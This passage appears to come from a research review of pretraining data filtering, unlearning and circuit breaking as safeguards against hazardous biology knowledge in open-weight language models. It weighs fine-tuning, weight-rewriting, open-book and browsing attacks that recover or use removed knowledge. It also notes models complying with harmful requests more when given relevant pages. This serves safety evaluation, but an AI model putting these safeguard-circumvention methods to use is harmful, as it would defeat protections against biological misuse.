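| T rises and V stays at guessing, while the same procedure uncovers hidden knowledge in another model | The model newly learned T, and V is probably absent or only faintly stored |
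| T rises and V stays at guessing, with no such check on the procedure | The model newly learned T, and the status of V is open |
| V rises by a few points, and the model scores just as well without seeing the questions | The model learned the test format |
| V rises mainly on questions that resemble T | New learning carried over to related facts |
| V rises after training on text that has nothing to do with the subject, and the model needs to see the questions | V was dormant |
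| Neither T nor V rises | The training failed, so the result is uninformative |

The same filtered model might learn the format, generalise a little from T and have a few leaked facts, and its total score won't separate the three. Comparing its answers with the twin's, question by question, would help. Leaked facts should turn up among the questions that the twin also gets right, while gains from format should fall on questions where the longest option gives away the answer, whether or not the twin knows it.

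### Did the tests of filtered models use separate facts?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on papers that contained many of the exam's answers, so the rise in scores can't show whether the models learned those answers during fine-tuning or already had some of them.

The biological sequence models were tested on held-out sequences, but these aren't separate facts if they come from the same virus families as the training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that even training on non-viral proteins improved predictions for viral ones. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing on separate facts by holding out a whole genus, but they had no otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison.

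Someone could run the proper test on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released by splitting a cleaned set of biology questions into T and V, then fine-tuning both the filtered model and its twin on T. The main obstacle is statistical noise, because the filtered models trail the twin by only eight or nine points on the 868 multiple-choice questions. With 157 held-out questions, the standard error of a score near 35% is 3.8 points, so even a complete return to the twin's level would be barely distinguishable from chance. Rotating the split so that every question is held out once would reduce the error, and using a twin with stronger biology performance would give a larger gap to measure.

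## Whether slow recovery proves that knowledge is absent

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones. Treating that delay as evidence that the knowledge is absent assumes that a model relearns slowly when it has nothing to build on. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the amount a model's weights reveal about a subject does not determine how many fine-tuning steps the model needs to learn it. They also claim that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artifact of how the weights happened to be written. The mathematics supports the general argument well, but the experiment behind the specific claim is small and differs a lot from the original attack.

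### Mutual information and recovery time

The mutual information of two quantities A and B, which Deeb and Roger used to define successful deletion, is the uncertainty about A before you see B, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. If an answer is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949, H is one bit. Weights that determine which year it is contain one bit of information about the date, and weights that leave both years equally likely contain none.

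Rosati and colleagues apply the measure to the hazardous documents, which they treat as a random draw from all the documents that might have existed on the subject. A perfect filter leaves zero information by this measure too. They point out that the model may still know something about the subject, since permitted text can teach some of the same things.

Recovery time is the first step of fine-tuning at which the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold ε:

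τ = min { t : L(θₜ) ≤ ε }

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps. Recovery time counts only training steps, so anything the attacker does to the model before the first step is free.

A developer would like to promise that a model with zero information takes at least N steps to recover. The promise has to hold for every such model, so N can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest one.

### The same function with different weights

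A model with two weights, a and b, might output abx for an input x. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 4, b = 0.25 then give the same output for every input. Anyone can convert either version into the other without loss, so both carry the same information about the training data.

Two versions of a model can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. Suppose the model outputs abx, with a = b = 1 in the first version and a = 4, b = 0.25 in the second, and fine-tuning should teach it to output 2 when x is 1, with the loss ½(ab − 2)². Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and here the effect of a depends on the size of b, and vice versa. With a step size of 0.01, one step raises the first version's output from 1 to 1.02 (a = b = 1.01) and the second's from 1 to 1.16 (a = 4.0025, b = 0.29), a change eight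 times as large. In a large model, rewriting the weights in this way has much the same effect as giving different weights different learning rates.

Rosati and colleagues use the two-weight model for an extreme case. The task is to output x, which is either 1 or −1. If a = 0, the output is always zero whether b is 1 or 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. Starting from a = 0, b = 1, one training step of size 1 gives a = 1, b = 1, which solves the task perfectly. Starting from a = 0, b = 0, the model never learns, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight and both are zero. Showing that the output contains no information about the right answer therefore guarantees only that learning the task takes at least one step.

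They built a larger example on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They froze the model and trained a small added part to sort news articles into four categories. At the start, the added part gave the same output for every article, so its output carried no information about the category. They prepared 14 versions that differed only in the size of certain frozen weights. At one fixed learning rate, the fastest version reached 70% accuracy after a single step, another took 306 steps, and several had not reached it after 500. Raising the learning rate to compensate would have made every slow version as fast as the original, except the one whose frozen weights were exactly zero.

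### A trace that fades but stays readable

The order of the training data also affects recovery time. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model whose only weight, θ, starts at zero and is also the model's output. One hazardous example has the label Y, which is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and every safe example has the label 0. The loss is ½(θ − label)², so a training step of size 0.5 moves θ halfway to the label of the current example.

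If the model sees the hazardous example last, θ ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If five safe examples follow, each halves θ, so its magnitude falls to 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.016. In both cases the sign of θ determines Y, so the weight contains the full bit.

An attacker then fine-tunes on the hazardous example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss is 0.02 or less. The loss reaches 0.02 when θ is within 0.2 of Y, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. If c is the size of the trace, the recovery time is the smallest whole number s for which

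(1 − c) × 0.9ˢ ≤ 0.2

| Hazardous example | Trace c | Information about Y | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 9 steps |
| Followed by five safe examples | 0.016 | 1 bit | 16 steps |
| Filtered out | 0 | none | 16 steps |

The knowledge in the middle row is dormant, but it recovers no faster than knowledge that was never there. An evaluator who only counted steps could therefore not tell the faded trace from a perfect filter, although one who checked the sign of the weight could find the answer.

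The example is deliberately simple and has no noise. In a real model, thousands of other updates might make such a small trace undetectable. The difference in recovery time also comes entirely from the starting loss, which an evaluator could measure without fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-160M by placing a fixed amount of training on a target task at different points in a stream of general text. The later the model was trained on the task, the faster it tended to relearn it. Relearning time fell sharply near the end of the stream for news classification and dipped less for a text-generation task. They did not measure the information in these models. The effect could also have mattered in the original biology study, because the unfiltered comparison model was trained on its academic papers in the last stage of pretraining, leaving little later training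 to weaken what it had learned from them.

### Slow recovery in models that had seen the material

An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, is a direct counterexample to the idea that slow recovery means the knowledge is absent. Rosati and colleagues trained the model to sort news articles, then applied an unlearning method that cut its accuracy at telling world news from business news to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The unlearned model took 252 updates on average to relearn the distinction, more than three times the 75 needed by a copy that had never trained on the articles. The comparison isn't clean, because the untrained copy was also much worse at the categories that the unlearned model was supposed to keep. In a single run, rewriting the unlearned model without changing its outputs cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25.

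Rewriting a model's weights can also slow recovery, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this as a defence in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They started from a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology but regained a WMDP-Bio score above 60% within 20 to 120 fine-tuning steps, depending on the learning rate. They then rewrote its weights in a way that removed no knowledge and left its answers unchanged, but made fine-tuning unstable. When the rewriting was strong enough, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate they tried. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger.

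Glarou and Jaggi greatly slowed recovery by changing pretraining. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match its unfiltered twin, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. Both models used the same filter, so more thorough removal of documents can't explain the 20-fold difference.

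Oddly, the model that recovered more slowly may carry more information about the removed facts than the faster one. Only the slower model was exposed to the removed documents, and training a model to find a true statement improbable changes the model in a way that depends on the statement. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their method reduces the medical knowledge left in the model or changes how the model organises it.

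Their results also show that a worse starting point doesn't guarantee a longer recovery. In one variant, ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimiser's running record of past updates. At 224 million parameters, the medical loss was 25 above the twin's with a shared record and 8 above it with separate records. Yet the model with the shared record needed only 2.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model with filtering alone, while the model with separate records needed 3.4 times as many.

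### The test on the released models

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the strong-filter and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They trained on 1,173 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and held out the other 100. Each run updated all of the model's weights and made a single pass through the training set, in 293 updates of four questions each. They did three runs per model, with the questions in a different order each time. They also rewrote the filtered model's weights to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model's to make it learn more slowly. This rewriting required no training or data and did not change either model's answers before fine-tuning.

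| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Strong filter, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

After rewriting, the filtered model matched its twin's training accuracy, and the slowed twin fell behind the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their data support only the narrower claim they make later in the paper, where they limit the finding to "these runs and budget" and say that it restricts what a developer can guarantee, not whether filtering is useful.

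Equal training accuracy does not show equal knowledge, because a model can memorise the answers it trains on. The rewritten filtered model scored 15 points higher on its training questions than on the held-out ones, compared with 9 points for the unfiltered model, so more of the filtered model's training score probably came from memorised answers. It was still six points behind the unfiltered model on the held-out questions.

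That six-point gap is uncertain. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, and the ± values in the table cover only variation across the three orderings of the training data. The 8.7 points that rewriting added to the filtered model's held-out score are uncertain for the same reason.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from knowledge of biology. Rosati and colleagues used the full benchmark, including the 405 shortcut questions, on which the filtered model trailed its twin by 24 points. About 32% of the questions should be of this kind, so a model that quickly learned the shortcuts and caught up only on those questions would gain about eight points overall, which is close to what rewriting added. Repeating the test on the 868 repaired questions, or in the cloze format, would show how much of the gain remains without the shortcuts.

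The comparison also lacks a fifth row for the unfiltered model rewritten to learn fast. An attacker who can speed up the filtered model can presumably speed up the unfiltered one too. If the unfiltered model had then learned faster than the filtered one again, the filter would have kept some of its advantage.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the whole benchmark before any attack. Rewriting doesn't change the model's answers, so the slowed model started at the same score. If the 100 held-out questions are typical of the benchmark, it scored ten points lower after fine-tuning. In that case, the rewriting did more than slow the learning, because fine-tuning seems to have damaged what the model already knew.

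### How close the test is to the original attack

The original attack used 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The newer one used exam questions and processed less than a thousandth as much text, assuming 100 to 200 tokens per question. Training on exam questions directly teaches a model the format and its shortcuts, while training on papers mostly teaches their contents. In the newer attack, the filter made little difference to speed even before anyone rewrote the weights. The two released models reached 60% training accuracy after 150 and 125 updates, and because Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy only every 25 updates, this is the smallest nonzero difference they could have recorded. Their test therefore reproduced little of the original resistance that it would need to explain.

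The effect of rewriting also depends on the optimiser. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, for which their formula gives the exact effect. Developers more often fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant, which scales each weight's update according to its recent gradients. Rewriting should still change how such an optimiser behaves, but the formula no longer gives the size of the change.

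Recovery time depends on ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. In their February experiments, Rosati and colleagues attacked the same strong-filter model with a variant of Adam and without rewriting its weights. Its WMDP-Bio score passed 60% after about 126 steps at one learning rate, but had reached only 48% after 510 steps at a lower one. At the higher rate, nine Llama models that had undergone unlearning or similar treatment took between 20 and 66 steps. The filtered model was therefore still the slowest, but it also had a different and weaker base model.

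O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in the same month as the October paper, still describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, because undoing it takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing methods applied after pretraining. The rewriting test does not contradict this, since it included no circuit-broken or unlearned biology model. To challenge the original result directly, someone would have to repeat the long attack using the papers, choose the best rewriting and learning rate for each model separately, and score every model on the repaired questions.

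### What absence does guarantee

The dispute involves two easily confused claims: that filtering kept knowledge out of the weights, and that a model without the knowledge must be slow to acquire it. Rosati and colleagues refute the second as a general rule, but the evidence for the first doesn't depend on it. The strong-filter model scored 13 points below its twin on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning, and rewriting does not change that difference. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored the circuit-broken models' answers but did not improve the filtered models' answers. This contrast would be equally good evidence if the circuit-broken models had recovered slowly.

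If neither the weights nor the attacker's text contains information about a fact, the fine-tuned model can only guess it, whatever optimiser the attacker uses and however they modify the model. Absence therefore guarantees that the model can't recover the fact, but not that fine-tuning will take a given number of steps. Deeb and Roger's held-out test relies on this guarantee about facts.

The one-step example doesn't break this guarantee, because its answer was always a copy of the input, a rule the model could learn from a single example. Arbitrary facts, such as the birth years of invented people, follow no such rule. An attacker with large enough batches might teach a model a thousand of them in a few steps, but would still need text that contains all thousand.

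## What hazardous text in the prompt tests

A user who has a paper containing a fact the model lacks can paste the paper into the prompt in seconds instead of fine-tuning the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit remains in this case by asking their models questions with and without a passage that contained the answer.

### The same questions with and without the abstract

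The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers, which they had also used for the main fine-tuning attack, and had it write 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question was supposed to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the paper. A non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered every question without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

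O'Brien and colleagues published the scores as a bar chart without printed values. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and slightly below the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. The chart in the conference paper has no bar for circuit breaking without a filter, but O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that circuit breakers do much better than filtering on this test.

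If T is the unfiltered twin's score and F the filtered model's, the share of the filter's benefit that survives when the user supplies the passage is

(T_open − F_open) / (T_closed − F_closed)

In an invented example, the abstract raises the twin's score from 50% to 90% and the filtered model's from 28% to 86%. The filter's benefit shrinks from 22 points to 4, so 18% of it remains. O'Brien and colleagues' description of their results suggests that the real share was also small but above zero.

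They suggest that some of the benefit survives because a model does best when it can use both its weights and the prompt. It may also be that a few abstracts don't fully answer their questions, so the twin's stored knowledge still helps, or that the filtered models are worse at reading virology because they have seen so little of it. Editing each abstract so that a different option becomes correct could separate these explanations. Stored knowledge would then not help the twin and might even mislead it, so if the filtered model still scored lower, the cause would be weaker reading.

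### What open-book success shows about the weights

If a passage says that an invented Dr Marlow was born in 1931 and the question asks for the year, any model that can read the passage can answer. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model had encountered Dr Marlow before. Deeb and Roger's measure of information makes this exact. Write C for the passage, Y for the answer and θ for the weights. The information that the weights add once the passage is known is

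I(θ; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, θ)

If the passage settles the answer, no uncertainty remains, so both terms on the right are zero. The weights therefore add no information about the answer, whether or not the model learned the fact in pretraining. A filtered model's open-book success with the abstract is therefore not evidence that it has dormant knowledge or that hazardous documents got past the filter.

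The open-book score helps explain the closed-book one. A filtered model might fail a virology question because it lacks the relevant knowledge. It might also be unable to parse the question, perhaps because the filter removed most of the vocabulary. If the model answers the same question correctly with the abstract in the prompt, it can handle the wording and format, so missing knowledge is the more likely reason for its closed-book failure.

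The circuit-broken models, by contrast, fail the open-book test even though the prompt contains the answer. Missing knowledge can't explain that failure, so something must be disrupting how they process the text. This supports the earlier explanation of circuit breaking's low multiple-choice scores.

However, some questions may require very little understanding. If the correct option repeats a phrase from the abstract and the others don't, a model can find it by matching words. The three requirements for the questions don't rule this out. The test would measure comprehension better if the options were reworded so that none of them shared distinctive phrases with the abstract.

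### Language models trained without names

Another experiment tested whether models can use facts that they never stored. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in their pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept dates and numbers. A name had the same placeholder throughout a document, but the numbering applied only within that document, so the model could follow a story without building up facts about a particular person. They trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text and a twin of each on the original text.

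The knowledgeless models scored close to chance on closed-book factual questions. When the prompt included the relevant text, they did better than their twins. The scores below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Task, with the relevant text supplied | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, questions from real searches | 25.9 | 30.6 |
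| FEVER, checking claims against evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |

The advantage remained when a search program chose the passages. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a knowledgeless model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 63.4 and its twin scored 52.8. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 10% for its twin.

The near-chance closed-book score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions with placeholders and restored them only in the output. Without a passage about PERSON1, the model can't tell where PERSON1 was born, so it would fail such a question whatever its weights contained. They report that their results were similar when they varied this step. Their name-finding program also missed 10% to 13% of the names, so the models saw some real ones.

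The open-book scores don't depend on how little the weights contain, but fine-tuning may have raised them. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, which gave the models practice in extracting answers from text. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no such practice for the open-book test. Knowledgeless models were also trained on the ordinary vocabulary of every subject, including medicine and law, whereas a hazard filter removes much of one subject's vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues' results show that a model can use a fact about someone who never appeared in its training data. The biology results extend this to a subject that hardly appeared there.

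The knowledgeless models beat their twins, while the filtered biology models did slightly worse than theirs. Cohen and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining encourages a model to answer from memory even when the prompt contains better evidence. Removing names weakens that habit across all subjects. A hazard filter removes only one subject, so it probably does little to change the habit.

### Supplying the missing piece

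A year before the biology experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that neither unlearning facts nor leaving them out of pretraining could stop a model from using them once they were in the prompt. They reported no experiments, but gave an example. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

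They call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after deletion and x a question about the deleted subject, the claim is that for some prompt,

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

The argument applies directly to hazard filters. Shumailov and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can remove a subject more thoroughly than never training on it, and even a model that never trained on tigers can use a definition of them in its prompt. They conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect such screening to have limits too. Developers can do this screening only for models they host.

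The example doesn't address how hard it is to supply the missing information. A tiger can be defined in one sentence, and the user in the example already knows the definition. The strong filter in the biology study removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, which is more than any user could put into a prompt. A user needs only the parts relevant to their question, but someone new to the subject may not know which parts those are. The argument shows that a filter can't guarantee that the model fails once the user has supplied the missing facts, but not how much text the user has to supply. An evaluator could measure how many tokens of supplied text a filtered model needs to match its unfiltered twin, much as the fine-tuning experiments measured tokens of training.

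### Fine-tuning before the open-book test

Filtering and circuit breaking failed against different attacks. The filtered models could use the abstract in the prompt, and fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. Combining the two defences helped when the attacker used only one of these methods. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, no defence held up.

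The likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and left a filtered model that could use text in its prompt normally. If so, the attacker may not need any hazardous text for the fine-tuning, because training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the answers of circuit-broken models trained on unfiltered data. The combined attack would then require only one short fine-tuning run on harmless text and a paper to paste into the prompt.

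The chart shows the models closed-book, open-book, and open-book after fine-tuning, but it leaves out closed-book after fine-tuning, which would help to test this explanation. If the attackers trained on the same WMDP papers as in the main experiment, the models had already seen the papers behind the questions. The missing score would show how many answers they could give without the abstract. A low closed-book score and a high open-book score would mean that fine-tuning had mainly restored the ability to read. If both were high, the models could have learned the answers during fine-tuning.

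Despite this result, the two defences together still block users who can paste text but can't fine-tune the model. Most customers of a developer-hosted model fall into this group.

### Examples, related pages and several documents

Text in the prompt can help a model in different ways, and a higher score means something different in each case.

| Text added to the prompt | What a higher score suggests | Tested by O'Brien and colleagues? |
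|---|---|---|
| Worked questions and answers | Better use of the test format, or stored knowledge that plain questions missed | Yes, with 16 examples |
| A passage that states the answer | The model can read and use the passage | Yes |
| A passage on the subject that does not state the answer | Stored knowledge, or a correct inference from the passage | No |
| Several documents that give the answer only when combined | The model can connect facts from different sources | No |

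The worked examples don't contain the answer to the next question, so they can test for dormant knowledge, which an abstract can't do. With these examples in the prompt, the filtered models scored below their unfiltered counterpart.

A related passage without the answer could be an even better test for dormant knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) included this condition in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents from a search before it answers.) They asked five released models 346 harmful questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. The models' average accuracy was 17% without documents, 66% when one of the documents contained the answer, 12% with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and 2% with unrelated documents.

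Most of the documents' benefit therefore came from the answer itself. The models had learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a model may say that the documents don't contain the answer even if it could have answered from memory. The lower scores in the last two conditions therefore don't mean that the documents erased knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had no unfiltered twins for these models, but their four conditions would suit a filter experiment. If related pages raised the unfiltered twin's score and left the filtered model's unchanged, the pages would probably be helping the twin recall knowledge that only it had stored.

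Relevant pages can have this effect even when they argue against the harmful request. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models web pages that included warnings about the requested behaviour and arguments against it. The pages raised the models' harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. Nawal and colleagues attribute the harmful content to the models rather than the pages. These models had learned to refuse such requests, so the pages probably made them more willing to use what they already knew.

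The open-book score of a model with safety training can therefore depend on how well it reads the text, what it already knows and whether the text changes its willingness to answer. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training, so refusals are unlikely to have affected their scores much. A developer who repeats the test on a finished chat model would have to account for refusals, either by training them away in both twins or by recording them separately from wrong answers.

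Questions that require several documents are closer to real research. For example, a model might read in one document that the museum's oldest clock and the town hall's clock have the same maker, and in another that Thomas Reed made the town hall's clock. It has to combine the two to conclude that Reed made the museum's clock. Success on single abstracts doesn't guarantee success on longer chains, because small differences between models can add up. Suppose a filtered model gets each step right 90% of the time and its twin 95%, with independent errors. They differ by only five points on one step, but on a task that needs ten correct steps, the filtered model succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the twin 60% (0.95¹⁰). The open-book test would then greatly understate the filter's effect.

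The gap could also shrink, because another document may explain what the model failed to understand in the first one. The released biology models are poorly suited to testing which effect is larger, because they have the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, which has a context window of 2,048 tokens, and the WMDP papers average about 6,200 tokens. A test could still use several abstracts or short extracts, but a realistic one would need filtered models with a longer context window.

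### Does someone who has the passage need the model?

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues question how much the open-book result matters for risk. They write that a model that can find hazardous information with a search tool likely adds little risk, because a person could use the same tool without the model. On this view, the filter is successful if the model knows no more about the hazard than a person could find with a search engine.

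Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract. If Claude did so, a person who has the abstract gains almost nothing on these questions from a model that reads it for them. The test shows whether filtering stops a model from using hazardous text, but it can't show that a model with the text makes anyone more dangerous.

The opposing argument is that reading one page is the easiest part of the work. A person first has to know what to search for, then pick out the useful papers, reconcile them where they disagree and apply the result to a problem that none of them describes. A model can do some of this much faster than a beginner. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that in OpenAI's earlier work, browsing substantially raised models' scores on biology risk tests. Some of these tests ask a model to find mistakes in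 laboratory protocols or explain unexpected results, so searching for a single sentence is seldom enough. Better scores with a browser show that search helps the model, but they don't measure how much the model helps a person who can already search.

Much of the text a filter removes was public when the developer collected it, so a determined user may still find it. But filtering can also deprive the model of what it would have learned from reading thousands of such documents, including the technical terms to search for and the results that later work has overturned. A filtered model might therefore be worse at searching than an otherwise identical unfiltered model, even if it understands the documents it is given equally well. The open-book test can't detect this, because the experimenters had already found the right abstract for every question.

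An experiment with people would address the dispute directly. Three groups would do the same harmless stand-in task with a search engine. The first would have no model, the second would also have the filtered model, and the third would also have its unfiltered twin. The filtered model's added help is the second group's average score minus the first's, and the filter's benefit is the third group's average minus the second's. If O'Brien and colleagues' footnote is right, the added help should be close to zero. If models are valuable mainly for finding and combining sources, the added help could be large even when the filter works as intended.

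Both sides may be right about different tasks. The footnote is convincing about looking up a published fact, where a filtered model that can read the page adds little risk. It is less convincing about a long project that uses many sources, because the open-book test didn't include such a project.

### Giving the documents to trusted users

A model's ability to use hazardous text in its prompt could also be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could host one filtered model for all users and connect it to a database of dual-use documents only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

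The usual alternative is to train a model on the material and then train it to refuse questions about it. Someone who gets past the refusals can obtain whatever the weights contain. With a good filter, getting past the refusals would yield much less, because the hazardous knowledge would be in a database that the developer controls separately. Untrusted users could still paste papers into the prompt themselves, so the developer would also have to screen prompts, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend.

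This arrangement conflicts with circuit breaking, which would also stop the model from using the database for trusted users. A developer who wanted both would probably have to run two versions of the model. The open-book results suggest that a trusted user would lose little by using a filtered model for questions that one abstract can answer. The loss might be larger for research questions that draw on many papers, because a small gap can grow over several steps.

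### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with a browser

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, came closer to a research task because the attackers could fine-tune the model and let it browse the web. OpenAI had screened the model's pretraining data, particularly for hazardous biology, using filters from its earlier GPT-4o model, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but cannot build such a model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times the price of one fine-tuning run in the biology study. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and let it use a browser throughout. They trained it on biology tasks and also taught it to stop refusing. The training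 included the WMDP biology questions, so WMDP was no longer a fair test and the researchers used other evaluations.

They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. A model at the "High" level could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers often leave out, and lower on the other three internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, although some of its training data targeted that skill. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

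*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology evaluations, OpenAI found that another existing open-weight model scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them. Any conclusion about added risk also applies only to the models available in mid-2025.

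These results measure the model's total capability, which is what matters for deciding whether to release it. The final score reflects what the model had learned despite the filter, what the fine-tuning taught it and what it found with the browser. The filter's effect is the difference between that score and the score of an unfiltered gpt-oss with the same fine-tuning and browser, but OpenAI reported no such model. Without the filter, the score might have been the same or much higher.

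OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini, which showed no clear loss of biology performance in gpt-oss, doesn't fill the gap. The researchers made the comparison fairer by removing o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture. But they say the models' pretraining differed in that gpt-oss had less biology data, and they don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the same hazard filters. If it did, the comparison tests only the effect of reducing the biology data. They suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more biology pretraining, but that follows only if the reduction did little to weaken the model.

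Measuring the filter's effect would require testing gpt-oss and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, each with and without browsing, after the same fine-tuning. The difference between their scores without browsing would show how much capability the filter had removed, and the difference with browsing would show how much of that loss an attacker could not make up by searching. Training a second version of gpt-oss for this would cost too much for most developers, but they could compare a smaller pair of models that can still use a browser. Without such a pair, a model could pass or fail a worst-case test because of its general ability, regardless of how much its filter had removed.

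## Whether the tests agree on the best method, and whether small models predict large ones

Few developers can afford to train an unfiltered twin of a model as large as gpt-oss, but researchers working with much smaller models have trained one at every size and run both static tests and fine-tuning attacks on several methods. Their results show whether the same method does best on both tests, and whether the best method on a small proxy model is still the best at a larger size.

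Rathi and Radford used nearly the same set-up as Glarou and Jaggi. Both teams pretrained on educational web pages, removed medicine and checked whether this also made the models worse at biology. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. In their attacks, both teams fine-tuned the model on PubMed papers until it matched its twin, choosing the learning rate separately for each model.

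Both teams compared a document filter with a token filter. Token filtering might work better because a document filter discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, and about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

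Glarou and Jaggi also tested two methods that build on the document filter. DETER, their own method, adds occasional suppression steps during pretraining. The other applies RMU to the finished document-filtered model.

### Four methods in two different orders

The scores below are for Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. Task loss measures how improbable the correct answer is under a model, averaged over the answer's tokens. The table shows how much higher each filtered model's task loss is than that of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

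| Method | Rise in medical task loss | Rise in biology task loss | Fine-tuning tokens to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |

A rise of 1.27 means the model gives each token of the right answer, on average, about 3.6 times less probability than its twin does. A rise of 4.69 means about 109 times less. RMU removes the most medicine by this measure but comes third in the fine-tuning test. The other three methods rank in the same order relative to each other on both.

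RMU's fall is easy to explain, because the RMU model and the document-filtered model came from the same pretraining run. RMU removed no further text from the data, so the extra 3.42 of task loss must come from the changes it made to the weights afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned in steps of 40,960 tokens. On average, the document-filtered model needed about two and a half steps to reach parity and the RMU model just under four, so undoing RMU took the attacker little more than one extra step. This was also a favourable version of RMU, because Glarou and Jaggi had chosen the setting that took the most fine-tuning to undo among those that did acceptable damage elsewhere.

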